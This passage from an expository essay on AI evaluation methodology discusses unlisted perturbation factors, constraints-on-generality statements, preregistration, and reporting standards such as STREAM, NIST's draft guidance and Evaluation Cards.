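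Those percentages are shares of the proposals, so they don't measure how many conversations are affected. Writing in capitals might reverse the effect but occur in one message in a thousand, while a less dramatic factor could be present in half of all messages. Estimating the share of affected conversations requires a sample like the one from March.

The record also can't show that the remaining unlisted factors are harmless. The proposals are not a random sample of all possible changes, because nobody has a complete list to draw from. A panel might never think of the separator between examples, which had large effects in Su and colleagues' tests. Factors that have no effect separately may also have one in combination, and 40 factors give 780 pairs to test.

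Two panels that don't confer can be used to estimate roughly how many factors both have missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If the first panel finds 6 factors that matter, the second finds 5, and 3 are on both lists, the estimated total is 6 × 5 / 3 = 10. The panels have found 8 together, so about 2 remain. The estimate is probably too low, because both panels will think of the obvious factors first, which makes the overlap too large. It also leaves out any factor that neither panel could have imagined.

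### Constraints on generality and preregistration

Psychologists have a similar practice. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017), in *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, proposed that every empirical paper include a statement identifying and justifying the populations to which its findings apply. The statement also covers materials, procedures and the historical setting. A psychologist would therefore have to explain why a result with one set of photographs should hold with others, much as the researcher has to explain which sentences count as an opinion.

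The proposal covers unlisted factors with a stock closing sentence that begins, "We have no reason to believe that the results depend on other characteristics". This describes what the authors believe, so discovering a new disturbance does not make it false. FORRT's *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, a glossary entry, goes further and says readers assume that unlisted conditions are theoretically irrelevant to whether the effect replicates. That is close to the no-effect assumption. Simons and his co-authors expected later research to find more dependencies and encouraged researchers to look for them.

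*Generalizability is not optional* includes such a statement. The researchers tested whether people are less generous towards those who are socially distant from them, and found no evidence that they were among participants from rural Bangladesh and Indonesia. They name rural, resource-scarce populations in Asia as the target, and admit that they can only speculate about the conditions in which the finding will replicate. Two countries are weak support for so broad a target, but because the researchers named it, a team working in rural Nepal knows that its results would count as a test of the claim.

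This helps to prevent arguments about failed replications. *Constraints on generality statements are needed to define direct replication* (2018) notes that people can interpret differences in procedure flexibly, so it is often impossible to settle afterwards whether a replication was direct. If the first team in the dispute over M's one-word answers had stated its constraints, both laboratories would have known whether the claim covered such prompts.

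A constraints-on-generality statement need not give a minimum effect, a result that would refute the claim, or the share of cases in which the effect reverses. Simons and his co-authors give a sample statement for a study in which people were generally more willing to help someone who showed more distress, although a sizable minority were reliably less willing. It describes the videos and students for which the result should hold, but gives no figure for that minority. Constraints-on-generality statements also belong in a paper's discussion section, which authors usually write after seeing their results.

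Preregistration means recording the plan before collecting data, which the International Network describes as best practice for AI evaluations. It protects the analysis from later changes, but a researcher can still preregister a test of one wording in one conversation and then describe the result as a fact about M. The claim about M therefore needs both preregistration and a constraints-on-generality statement, which limits the conclusion.

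### Reporting standards for AI evaluations

The closest existing standard is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), written for developers' reports on whether models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. It asks for the exact model version, the active safeguards, a comparison of any automated judge with human graders or another judge, and the uncertainty of the results. Developers must also report results under major alternative conditions or say that they did not test any.

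STREAM's item on refutation also requires a report to describe, at minimum, what evidence could have significantly changed its conclusions. For full credit, the report must also state whether the developer preregistered those interpretations, publicly or with a credible third party. As worded, the item requires only this disclosure, not preregistration itself. That fits the purpose of the standard, which McCaslin and colleagues wrote to improve reporting rather than the underlying tests. Developers may change an interpretation later if they acknowledge the change, and STREAM does not require new data for an amended conclusion. Its first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks.

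Official guidance in 2026 has concentrated on what models can do. The International Network's guidance leaves out the interpretation of results and propensity evaluations, which measure how likely models are to behave in certain ways. The claim about M is about propensity, and most of the statement concerns interpretation, but the guidance on logging, judges and separate data still applies. In January 2026 NIST published a draft of voluntary guidance on benchmark tests (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). Another draft, opened for comment in November, covers how far AI systems increase what people can do (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

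The January draft warns that an analysis may not account for factors such as prompt format or the task environment, which can change the results, in a passage quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). It also advises evaluators to qualify their claims. The Princeton comment recommends that the draft also require repeated runs and reworded prompts. In the Princeton researchers' tests of 14 models, agents often coped with technical failures such as timeouts but remained vulnerable to trivial changes in the wording of instructions. A list of disturbances based on common causes of software failure would have omitted wording, the more important factor in these tests.

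Records of published results seldom include all the basic settings needed to reproduce them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, though some of the missing settings may appear in original reports that the shared databases did not capture. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

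Reuel and colleagues designed their reporting system to extract what evaluators have already published, and to leave commitments made before a test to preregistration. A reader could therefore learn from a complete card which release of M the researcher tested and at what temperature, but would have to look elsewhere for the result that would refute the claim, the amendment rule and the expiry date.
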